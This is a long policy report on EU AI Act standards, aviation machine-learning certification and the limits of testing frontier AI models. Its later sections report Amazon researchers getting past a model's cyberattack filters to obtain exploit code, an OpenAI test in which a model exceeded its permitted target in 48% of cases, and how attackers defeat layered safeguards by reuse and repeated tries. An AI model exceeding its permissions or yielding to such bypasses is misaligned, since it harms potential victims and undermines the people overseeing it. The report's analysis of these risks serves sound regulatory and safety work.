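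EN 18286 is a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation. It can help the job-ranking company show that it develops and monitors its product methodically, but it cannot establish that the rankings are accurate or fair. DO-178C, aviation's software standard, is used alongside the FAA's numerical failure limits, whereas the AI Act sets no comparable limits to accompany EN 18286.

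The missing standards may not supply accuracy thresholds either. The JRC, the Commission's scientific service, wrote in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that it might be impossible to prescribe them for every high-risk system, since the same requirements must cover a tool for hiring and one for border control. It expected the standards to tell providers how to choose suitable measures and thresholds, and what evidence to keep. That is sensible for such varied products, but it leaves each provider to propose how often its own system is allowed to be wrong.

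### Why were the standards late?

Much of the delay arose because the subject is new. The Commission prefers to build on international standards where it can, and some already existed for AI. But the JRC found that they mostly protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the people AI affects. A bank managing its own risks might worry about bad loans and lawsuits, but under the Act it must also consider the applicant its software wrongly turns down. The Commission therefore ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known management standard for AI, was unsuitable for Article 17, and JTC 21 had to write a new one.

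AI's novelty alone doesn't explain the delay, because standards for familiar products can be late too. Smith notes that the revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. European standards bodies can also move faster on a new subject. The European Commission requested standards for digital product passports (electronic records about a product) in 2024 and cited them in July 2026, about two years later. The first AI standard took nearly three and a half years. A passport standard mainly has to make data compatible, so experts' disagreements about it need not involve people's rights.

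Consensus rules probably made these disagreements slower to resolve. The JRC reported in 2024 that members often struggled to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, the Commission reviewed all the drafts and still found problems with their scope, level of detail and how they fitted together. Those are early design decisions, so shortening the administrative steps could not have been enough to meet the deadline.

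JTC 21's size made consensus harder. Smith counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls it the largest committee structure anyone in the standards community has witnessed. JTC 21 reported that many members had never drafted a standard. But its size also made it more representative. A small committee of experienced industry engineers might have worked faster but faced stronger objections to its membership.

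The experts were also short of money and time, because they depend on their employers, grants or their own free time. The EU programme StandICT.eu has given over €7 million to more than 900 European experts on digital standards, or roughly €8,000 each. That might cover travel and some working days, but not years of drafting. More pay would have helped experts to attend, but it would not necessarily have resolved their disagreements.

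The Commission also contributed to the delay. It sent its first request more than a year before the Act was final, so the committee could start early but had to work from a text that might still change. The revised request came almost a year after the Act's publication, at about the time the original deadline ran out. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission also missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for its own guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published a draft in May. Having government write the detail would not by itself have guaranteed speed.

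On this evidence, the main cause was that the EU asked a consensus committee to settle questions for which no accepted practice existed. It is not yet clear from the October 2025 measures that a smaller group can do better. EN 18286 was already within weeks of public enquiry when CEN and CENELEC announced the measures, so its publication is little evidence of whether a smaller group can do better on the six drafts that were furthest behind.

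### Who decides how much bias is too much?

Suppose the job-ranking program recommends 30% of qualified men for interview and 24% of equally qualified women. An engineer can measure this gap reliably, but whether an employer may use the program is a question about discrimination. Critics of the EU's approach object that an unelected committee of technical experts ends up answering it.

The Commission can reply that the standard is voluntary, the presumption of conformity can be rebutted, and discrimination law still applies. Its officials check that a standard offers the level of protection the Act requires. Parliament and member states can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Article 41 also lists a standard's failure to address fundamental rights adequately as a ground for the Commission to adopt common specifications.

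The checks work best on technical mistakes. Under the Commission's criteria, drafters should avoid interpreting legal requirements, but they should also write clearly enough to prevent arbitrary choices. Doing both is difficult for the 6-point gap between men and women. Drafters would be interpreting the law if they set a maximum gap, but without one the choice is left to the provider. Legislators or an equality authority could set the limit, and the committee could then specify how to measure the gap.

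The other objection is that large technology companies dominated the committee's work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made this complaint to the Ombudsman. The Commission responded with a 2025 survey by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. The survey does not settle the matter, because independent consultants may have industry clients. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for consultants to disclose their clients.

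Groups outside big business have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer association ANEC says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU supports this work with modest grants. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and ETUC about €366,000 for their work on all standards, not only those for AI.

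Outsiders cannot easily check how much this participation achieves. CEN and CENELEC treat working documents as confidential, and under their code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal who else took part or whom those people represented. Even the Commission can see only which national organisation appointed each expert. DIN, the German standards organisation, invited public comments on the draft of EN 18286 until 20 April 2026 and lists copies of it from €149.80 (DIN, 2026).

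### What the EU courts allow

The main EU limit on delegation comes from *Meroni*, a 1958 Court of Justice judgment. The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had let private bodies in Brussels administer a scheme that charged steelmakers to keep scrap prices even. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, not wide discretion to make policy, and had to be able to review the use of those powers against objective criteria.

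That limit would clearly allow a committee to specify how to measure an error rate, but not to make a binding decision about how much discrimination society should tolerate. The Commission can argue that it has not delegated that power, because standards are voluntary and have no legal effect until it cites them. US courts accept a similar argument when an agency has the final say. The argument becomes weaker if the Commission lacks the expertise to question the committee's choices, or if firms have no realistic alternative to the standard.

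In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish contractor sued a supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a building. The Court held that a harmonised standard cited by the Commission forms part of EU law, so the Court could interpret it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over how such standards are developed. The Commission has since tightened its checks and acknowledges that it must monitor the drafting in detail. Seven of its officials are registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21, where they explain the law and point out problems but do not vote or write the text. The Commission also maintains that it may not interfere with technical content if a standard meets the legal requirements.

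If these standards are law, people need to be able to read them. Public.Resource.Org, the nonprofit that won the US case on copying incorporated standards, also asked the Commission for copies of European standards, mostly on toy safety. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The ruling rested on the public's right of access to documents that EU institutions hold, not on copyright.

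The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It argues that the public has no right under the judgment to see drafts, minutes or lists of participants, because a draft has no legal effect before citation, and that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho observed that the Court had not decided whether the public may see documents about the drafting process. In November, she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her position is stronger where rights are at stake, because a citizen who can read the rule on biased hiring software only after it takes effect has lost the best chance to change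 it.

### A different route for general-purpose models

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Anthropic uses the same figure in its US proposal. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. No harmonised standard covers these duties, because the Commission left them out of its requests to CEN and CENELEC.

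Developers can instead follow a Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024 and appointed independent experts to lead it. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including model developers. The experts published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

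| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed text | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
| Who writes it | JTC 21, with votes by national standards organisations | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office |
| Benefit of following it | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption |
| Notified body | For some systems | No |
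| Main supervisor | National authorities | European Commission |
| Duties start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |

Timing partly explains the choice. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations. The new duties were due to apply just one year after the Act took effect, too soon to develop a consensus standard. There was also little settled practice to standardise, and a general-purpose model has no single stated purpose against which a committee could define an error.

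Central supervision was also more practical. Only a few companies train such models, so one office can deal with them directly, and 27 national authorities would have struggled to hire enough specialists. Standards could still be used later, since the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard appears.

The code took about ten months to write, but this does not prove that expert drafting under an agency is four times as fast as a standards committee, because the drafters did not need national votes and avoided one of the hardest questions. They let each developer define the level of systemic risk it considers acceptable. Much of the code concerns how a developer organises its work. One commitment, for example, requires it to assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. More than a year after the code appeared,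 the European Commission was still explaining how developers should interpret that commitment, in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Like the FAA's rules for small aeroplanes, the code was worded broadly and left details to be worked out later.

The Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, impose fines, and restrict the model or order its withdrawal. Developers do not need approval from the Commission or anyone else before releasing a model. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began, so there has been little time to find out whether one office can check what developers report about their own models.

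## Can aviation's standards bodies write a standard for machine learning?

Aviation's standards bodies began work on machine learning in 2019 and had not published a standard by late October 2026. Their task is narrower than the one the Commission gave JTC 21, because they deal only with equipment for aircraft and air traffic control and don't have to decide questions such as how much bias an employer may tolerate. The first edition will cover only models that stay fixed in service and whose failure would be classed as "major" at worst.

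### Why the software standard does not fit a trained network

Programmers write ordinary flight software line by line to carry out written requirements. Machine learning works from examples. To build a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, engineers collect images with the runway marked. A training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the marks.

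In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, explain why machine learning is a poor fit for DO-178C, aviation's software standard. One problem is traceability. A reviewer of the software that controls an aircraft's elevators can point to the line that checks the aircraft's speed and to the requirement it implements. The individual weights in a neural network don't correspond to requirements, and reading thousands of them would not tell the reviewer whether the network can recognise a wet runway.

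Structural test coverage is also almost meaningless for neural networks. It measures how much of a program the tests have run, so in ordinary code it reveals branches that the tests missed. A typical network performs the same calculations on every image, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage even though the network might miss every runway at dusk.

The data therefore acts as part of the specification. Engineers can write "find the runway" as a requirement, but the images and their labels determine what the network treats as a runway. A wrong label works like a wrong requirement, and if the team collected no images of snow, the data does not specify what the network should do in snow.

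The network installed in an aircraft may also differ slightly from the one engineers trained on powerful computers, because they convert it to run on a small processor. If the conversion rounds the weights, some borderline answers may change.

EUROCAE's working group writes on its web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities." Bezzecchi and colleagues answer that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, which describes a network with fixed weights more accurately. Engineers can expect the same answer when they rerun the same image, but they can't tell from reading the network how it will handle an image they have never tried.

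### What the joint committee has drafted

SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a machine learning standard through a joint committee, which SAE calls G-34 and EUROCAE calls WG-114. Companies, regulators and universities contribute, and the two chairs come from Airbus and Thales. The draft standard also has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft.

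The committee kept the existing standards unchanged and added a layer between them. SAE's methods still apply to the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C still applies to the code. The new layer covers the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. For the runway finder, the constituent would include the network and the code that crops each camera image, because a mistake in either could make the system miss the runway.

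The work on this constituent is called learning assurance, a term the committee shares with EASA. EASA defines it as planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the constituent meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, handles new inputs, and tolerates small disturbances. The part about correcting errors closely resembles the idea behind DO-178C, but the part about performance adds a measured result, which DO-178C does not supply.

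The draft still relies on the ordinary system safety assessment. If that assessment requires a software level higher than Level C, the level for "major" failures, the applicant cannot use the new standard.

Members of the committee have not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, and its slides present the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Simple statistics suggest another reason for caution. Suppose a system runs for *n* independent hours without failing. If the true failure rate were *p* per hour, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, so this is how many hours engineers need to be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*:

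- major, 10⁻⁵ per hour: 300,000 hours
- hazardous, 10⁻⁷ per hour: 30 million hours
- catastrophic, 10⁻⁹ per hour: 3 billion hours

A manufacturer might approach the first figure with recorded flights and simulation, but not the last. The same is true of ordinary software, but regulators accept a disciplined process instead because they have decades of experience with it. They have no comparable experience with trained networks.

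The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors. The omission of human factors is hard to dismiss after the 737 MAX, because whether a failure counts as major can depend on how the pilots respond. The committee is working on both subjects separately, but designers who use the first edition will have to look elsewhere for guidance on them.

### Finding a runway, from operating domain to evidence

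Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera system to outline the runway on a cockpit display during the approach. The pilots keep their other instruments and can look out of the window. The safety assessment classes a wrong outline as major, so Level C applies. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing among the uses that EASA expects. Researchers have built public image sets for the task, including LARD and its 2026 successor, both cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

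The engineers start with the operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work. They might choose paved runways, distances of 500 metres to 5 kilometres, day or night, and rain but not snow. They must also decide what should happen outside those limits. Here the safest choice is probably to remove the outline and tell the pilots.

The domain determines what data the engineers need. If they divide it into 3 kinds of light, 4 kinds of weather, 5 bands of distance and 10 types of runway, they have 600 combinations. At 100 images for each, they need 60,000 images. Images of some combinations, such as heavy rain at night on a rarely used type of runway, will be hard to find, so the engineers may have to simulate them and show that the simulations are realistic enough.

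EASA's guidance tells applicants to set requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of the data, and to verify that the data meets them. The engineers divide the images into three sets, one to train the network, one to adjust it during development and one for the final test. They should put all the images from an airport in the same set, because frames from the same approach are almost identical. If such frames were in both the training and test sets, the test would partly measure what the network had memorized.

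Next come the requirements for performance. The FAA has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to address, and each raises a practical question here:

| Characteristic | Question for the runway finder |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely does the outline match the marked runway? |
| Behaviour | What does the system draw inside its domain, and what does it draw over a motorway? |
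| Expected error | How large an error should pilots expect on a new approach? |
| Level of confidence | How sure are the engineers of the system's output? |
| Sensitivity | Does the outline jump when the camera shakes? |
| Data completeness | Do the images cover the whole domain? |

EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much performance may fall when the network processes new images. This is one of the hardest items to supply, because an average over thousands of test images is a poor guide to performance at an airport unlike any in the set, and mathematical bounds on networks are often too loose to be useful. EASA has sponsored a research project, MLEAP, on practical ways to produce such evidence.

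The engineers then convert the network for the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as well as before. The committee's draft requires this check after integration, because inspecting the software or the hardware alone would not reveal a loss of accuracy. The team follows DO-178C as usual for the surrounding code. EASA also expects the system to record data in service, so that the manufacturer can tell if real approaches start to differ from those in the test set.

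The applicant ends up with error rates for a stated domain and a record of how it obtained them. A regulator can question both. But the error rates apply only to conditions that somebody listed, and a condition missing from the list will also be missing from a test set built from it.

### How the publication date slipped

EUROCAE asked the committee to publish a statement of concerns within its first six months, describing where existing standards fall short. The committee published the statement in April 2021, well over a year after forming. Its next document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), is a 25-page taxonomy that sets no objectives to meet.

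The standard's first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited the public to comment until mid-September. At the time, the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that the release was "now scheduled" for mid-2026, which suggests that the date had already changed.

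EUROCAE did not publish ED-324 by the end of June. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that EUROCAE still listed it as a draft on 2 October, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The listing was unchanged on 27 October. The committee had also planned to publish worked use cases by mid-2026, but EUROCAE now expects the report on them in June 2027. Early applicants may therefore have the standard's objectives before they have the examples, much as makers of small aeroplanes had ASTM's standards for years before the FAA accepted a table linking them to the regulations.

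EUROCAE issued 33 publications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, so it can finish standards. Its members had advantages that JTC 21 lacked, including a shared profession, decades of joint drafting and a subject that does not require them to interpret fundamental rights. Their work on machine learning has still taken more than seven years. Both committees work by consensus, so the comparison cannot rule out consensus as a cause of delay, but it suggests that political disagreement was not the main obstacle. Engineers had no settled way to show that a trained network was safe enough, which made it hard for a committee to standardise one.

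### What EASA wrote without waiting

EASA published a roadmap in 2020 and guidance for the simplest uses of machine learning in 2021, without waiting for the committee. The second issue of that guidance, which EASA calls a concept paper, appeared in March 2024 and runs to 283 pages. It contains numbered objectives for data, training and verification, and methods that EASA expects to accept.

The concept papers are not legally binding, but EASA can apply their content to a particular project through special conditions, and reports that it has already done so. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. When EASA (2026) described its AI programme to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, it listed guidance, proposals and research but mentioned no approved system.

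EASA also decided how to classify the systems. Its AI levels describe the relationship between the system and the person using it, and they are separate from the software levels A to E:

- Level 0: the system processes information without direct contact with the user or a link to decisions.
- Level 1: the system assists a person.
- Level 2: the system takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight.
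- Level 3: the system operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

The runway outline is at Level 1. A system that used the same network to steer the aircraft while the pilots watched would be at Level 2, and its failure would probably be worse than major. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway* that it adjusts the assurance requirements for safety impact as well as the system's level of authority.

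EASA is proposing the binding framework in two steps. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The specifications respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through the sector's own legislation. They are general, and a second proposal will connect them to the rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the second proposal's date. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March and that, as of 10 September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal.

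An industry committee wrote DO-178C, but for machine learning EASA has itself written the classification, the assurance objectives and much of the explanation of how to meet them. Its rulemaking terms of reference also cover the certification specifications and acceptable means of compliance it will need to amend. The machine learning committee's share is the detailed development process that manufacturers can follow in every project, including the steps, records and links to existing standards. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, predicts that EASA will recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance.

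EASA has set conditions for that recognition. It wants the standard to serve both aircraft and air traffic services, cover the whole path from data to installed system, and reflect a wide range of industry practice. It has also worried that ED-324 would arrive too late for EASA's rulemaking.

The two texts overlap considerably, partly because EASA sits on the committee. Both include the constituent, learning assurance and the same general order of development. Some of this effort is duplicated, but applicants can work from EASA's draft if the standard is late. The European Commission had no such draft when JTC 21 fell behind. EASA could write one because it employs certification engineers and had run research projects with industry.

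### The FAA's approach, one project at a time

The FAA began later, in about 2022, with individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls for using existing methods wherever they work and starting with low-risk uses. The FAA also favours consensus standards, which it expects to adapt to new technology more quickly than regulation. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an "issue paper", which records the agreed method for showing compliance.

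Collins Aerospace used this process for a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm could do the job but needed much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating domain, its data and its training. The FAA approved an issue paper that covers several Technical Standard Orders. Under the paper, the network must meet the usual level of rigour even though it is only one part of a larger piece of software.

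The case shows that a US applicant can reach agreement with the FAA on a neural network without a finished standard. But it is about as easy as such cases get, because the function belongs at Level D, where a failure adds only slightly to the crew's work, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The older algorithm presumably also gave Collins a correct answer to compare with the network's for any input, which no formula can do for a photograph of a runway. The published account comes partly from Collins, since Cofer works there.

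The FAA's main objection to ED-324 is that it focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they install. The criticism is fair, because regulators have long experience connecting a careful process to good results in ordinary software but not in trained networks. Test results alone would not be enough either. An error rate means little if the test images leaked into the training set, and only records of the process can rule that out. The committee describes its draft as both performance-based and process-based, so the dispute is probably about how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

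Neither the FAA nor EASA had finished its guidance on certifying machine learning by 2026. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that both agencies are developing it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US Department of Transportation's repository, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently. If the two agencies require different evidence, a manufacturer may have to certify the same network twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether, though as manufacturers they would benefit from a single process.

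### Language models and systems that learn in service

The documents cover different techniques. The committee limits its standard by the severity of a failure, while EASA limits its guidance by both severity and the system's autonomy.

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Techniques | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Draft | Supervised learning, which uses labelled examples | Software up to Level C |
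| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published | Mainly supervised learning | AI Levels 1 and 2; at first, no software at Levels A or B |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Supervised and unsupervised learning | AI Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds AI Level 3 |
| FAA roadmap | Published | Fixed models first | Low-risk uses first |

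The first issue of ED-324 does not cover systems that learn in service, and the FAA will not consider them for its initial approvals. EASA's guidance also concentrates on fixed models under strict version control. A type certificate applies to a particular design, and a network that changes its own weights after approval is no longer the one the applicant tested. Even if the network is unchanged, an applicant that moves it to a new processor must work out which evidence it needs to produce again.

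In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. Engineers can train a system this way in a simulator and freeze it before installation. The committee plans to cover the technique in a second issue of ED-324, and EUROCAE has set a June 2027 target for a preliminary report on what would have to change. EASA (2026) included reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August.

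A standard for language models is further away. Developers usually train these models on unlabelled text and then refine them with methods that include reinforcement learning, so a standard limited to supervised learning does not cover them. NPA 2025-07 leaves generative AI for later. Waller's November 2025 slides place language models in a "hybrid" category of techniques that need guidance, and in September 2026 EASA put them on the agenda of its annual AI conference as an emerging technology.

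## What could a technical standard for a frontier model specify?

A standards body could already write useful requirements for how a frontier developer secures its models, reports incidents and documents its tests. But it could not yet set a numerical pass-fail limit for the model itself, like the 300 g limit for bicycle helmets. Engineers working on the runway finder can get closer to such a limit because they know what the system is for, where it will operate and how much harm a mistake could do.

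### Four things an aviation specification takes for granted

A wrong outline from the runway finder is always a failure because the system has one function, whereas the same output from a general-purpose model can be good or bad depending on who receives it. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with filters meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then got round the filters and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Both a company checking its own software and a criminal would want that output. A specification therefore can't classify it as a failure without reference to the user's purpose, which the developer usually can't verify.

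Aviation specifications also assume a bounded operating environment. The runway finder's engineers could list 600 combinations of light, weather, distance and runway type. A frontier model accepts any text a user can type, and customers connect it to email, databases and other software that its developer has never seen. A standard for one deployment would be easier to write than one for the model itself, because a developer can narrow the environment for a particular service, for instance by limiting which tools the model may use.

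Setting a failure target is harder. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent of the FAA's one in a billion per flight hour for frontier models, or even on the unit. A rate per hour means little for a service that millions of people use at once. A rate per request leaves out the volume. At a billion requests a day, one harmful answer in a million would mean 1,000 harmful answers a day. Most might do little damage, but one might help somebody build a weapon. AI would need something like aviation's severity classes, with a maximum failure rate for each.

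Experts also have to agree on how to test. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI released draft guidance on one kind of test in early 2026. At the time, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST (2026) reported in February that an international network of government AI institutes had reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests. The network published its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), in July.

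The limits of that document roughly show how far agreement extends. It does not cover how to build a test, how to interpret the results, or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a model's safeguards. It also omits the special problems of testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools, and NAAIMES refers readers to other documents on that subject. But a regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous would depend heavily on red-teaming, agent tests and interpretation.

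### What a clean test record can prove

The earlier calculation for trained networks also applies to individual trials. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. That limit is about 3% after a hundred trials without a failure and 0.3% after a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion per hour would take about three billion hours without a failure.

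The rule helps in interpreting developers' claims. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0%, a large improvement on this test. But if the zero came from 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a company that gave its agents a million such tasks might see 3,000 breaches.

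In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what such limits mean for aircraft. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average to see the first failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the improvement and extrapolate to the target. Using data from a real experiment, they calculated that the team would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on each answer. The calculated reliability is then very high, but only if the versions fail independently.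 Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for some time without failure, and found that the program has an even chance of running for the same time again. After a thousand hours without failure, for example, the observer has reason to expect roughly another thousand hours, not a billion.

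Aviation regulates how developers write software. Littlewood and Strigini quote an early edition of the RTCA software standard, whose drafters had looked for ways to estimate the probability of remaining errors. None deserved enough confidence for certification, so the drafters set no numerical requirement and gave guidance on good practice instead.

Littlewood and Strigini thought this was not good enough. A record of good practice is statistical evidence, but usually weak. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the expected chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92%. In their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that engineers had still collected little hard evidence on how well the recommended practices worked. They also noted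 that other people had used their argument to defend the RTCA approach, reasoning that a standard should not demand proof of a target that nobody can demonstrate by testing. Both sides accept the limits of testing but disagree about how much confidence to place in good practice instead.

Aviation regulators can draw on decades of service by similar software. Frontier developers have a much shorter record, and each new model can do things that earlier models could not. The formula assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, so even 92% would be too high for a model with new capabilities. A process standard could still improve how frontier developers work, but a regulator would have less reason than the FAA to infer that the resulting model is safe.

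Testing can support more modest claims. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidance for Britain's nuclear industry told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from other protection. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that claim at 95% confidence, which is feasible for a program that reacts to a fixed set of signals. An AI standard could similarly cap the reliability a developer may claim for any one safeguard.

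### Attackers do not choose inputs at random

The 3 ÷ *n* rule only works if the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. Attackers can break this condition for a safeguard by searching for prompts it misses, whereas the weather a runway finder encounters does not depend on which images it misreads.

How often a model's safeguards fail depends on who is prompting it as well as on the model. Suppose that one prompt in 10 million defeats the safeguards. A tester who draws a million prompts at random from ordinary traffic has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and would then conclude that the rate is below three in a million. That is correct for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and post it online, so the failure rate is close to 100% for anyone who has seen it.

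An attacker with no skill may still get past a safeguard by trying repeatedly. If the safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, and a developer can suspend an account after the tenth attempt. A standard that sets a blocking rate should therefore also require the developer to watch for repeated attempts.

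Developers usually combine several layers of defence. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, screens conversations with smaller AI systems called classifiers, and later analyses patterns of misuse. If two layers each let through one attack in 100 and failed independently, together they would let through one in 10,000. But the layers may not fail independently. In the experiments with multiple program versions, programmers made similar mistakes by accident, and an attacker deliberately looks for a prompt that passes both layers. A standard should therefore require tests of the layers together.

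A standard could also require testers to record how long a skilled red team, with a stated budget and level of access, takes to find a working bypass. This would be more like a burglary rating for a safe than a failure rate. The result would still depend on who was on the team, and it would go out of date as attack techniques spread.

A technical standard for frontier AI cannot easily leave deliberate misuse to separate standards, as aviation does with sabotage, because misuse is a large part of the danger. Two of the four risks on Anthropic's list for US regulation, biological weapons and cyberattacks, mainly concern people who want to use the model to do harm.

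### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same games.

The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. In the Provider Adapter harness, it could also reuse its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and a compressed history of the game. The testers also varied how much reasoning the model did before each move.

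| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning in one harness than with maximum reasoning in the other. In the Standard harness, it scored lower with a little reasoning than with none.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise long histories. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because its products use them. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. A common harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while a company's own harness better shows what its model can do in practice. The two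 kinds of score are easy to confuse, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol from the other harness.

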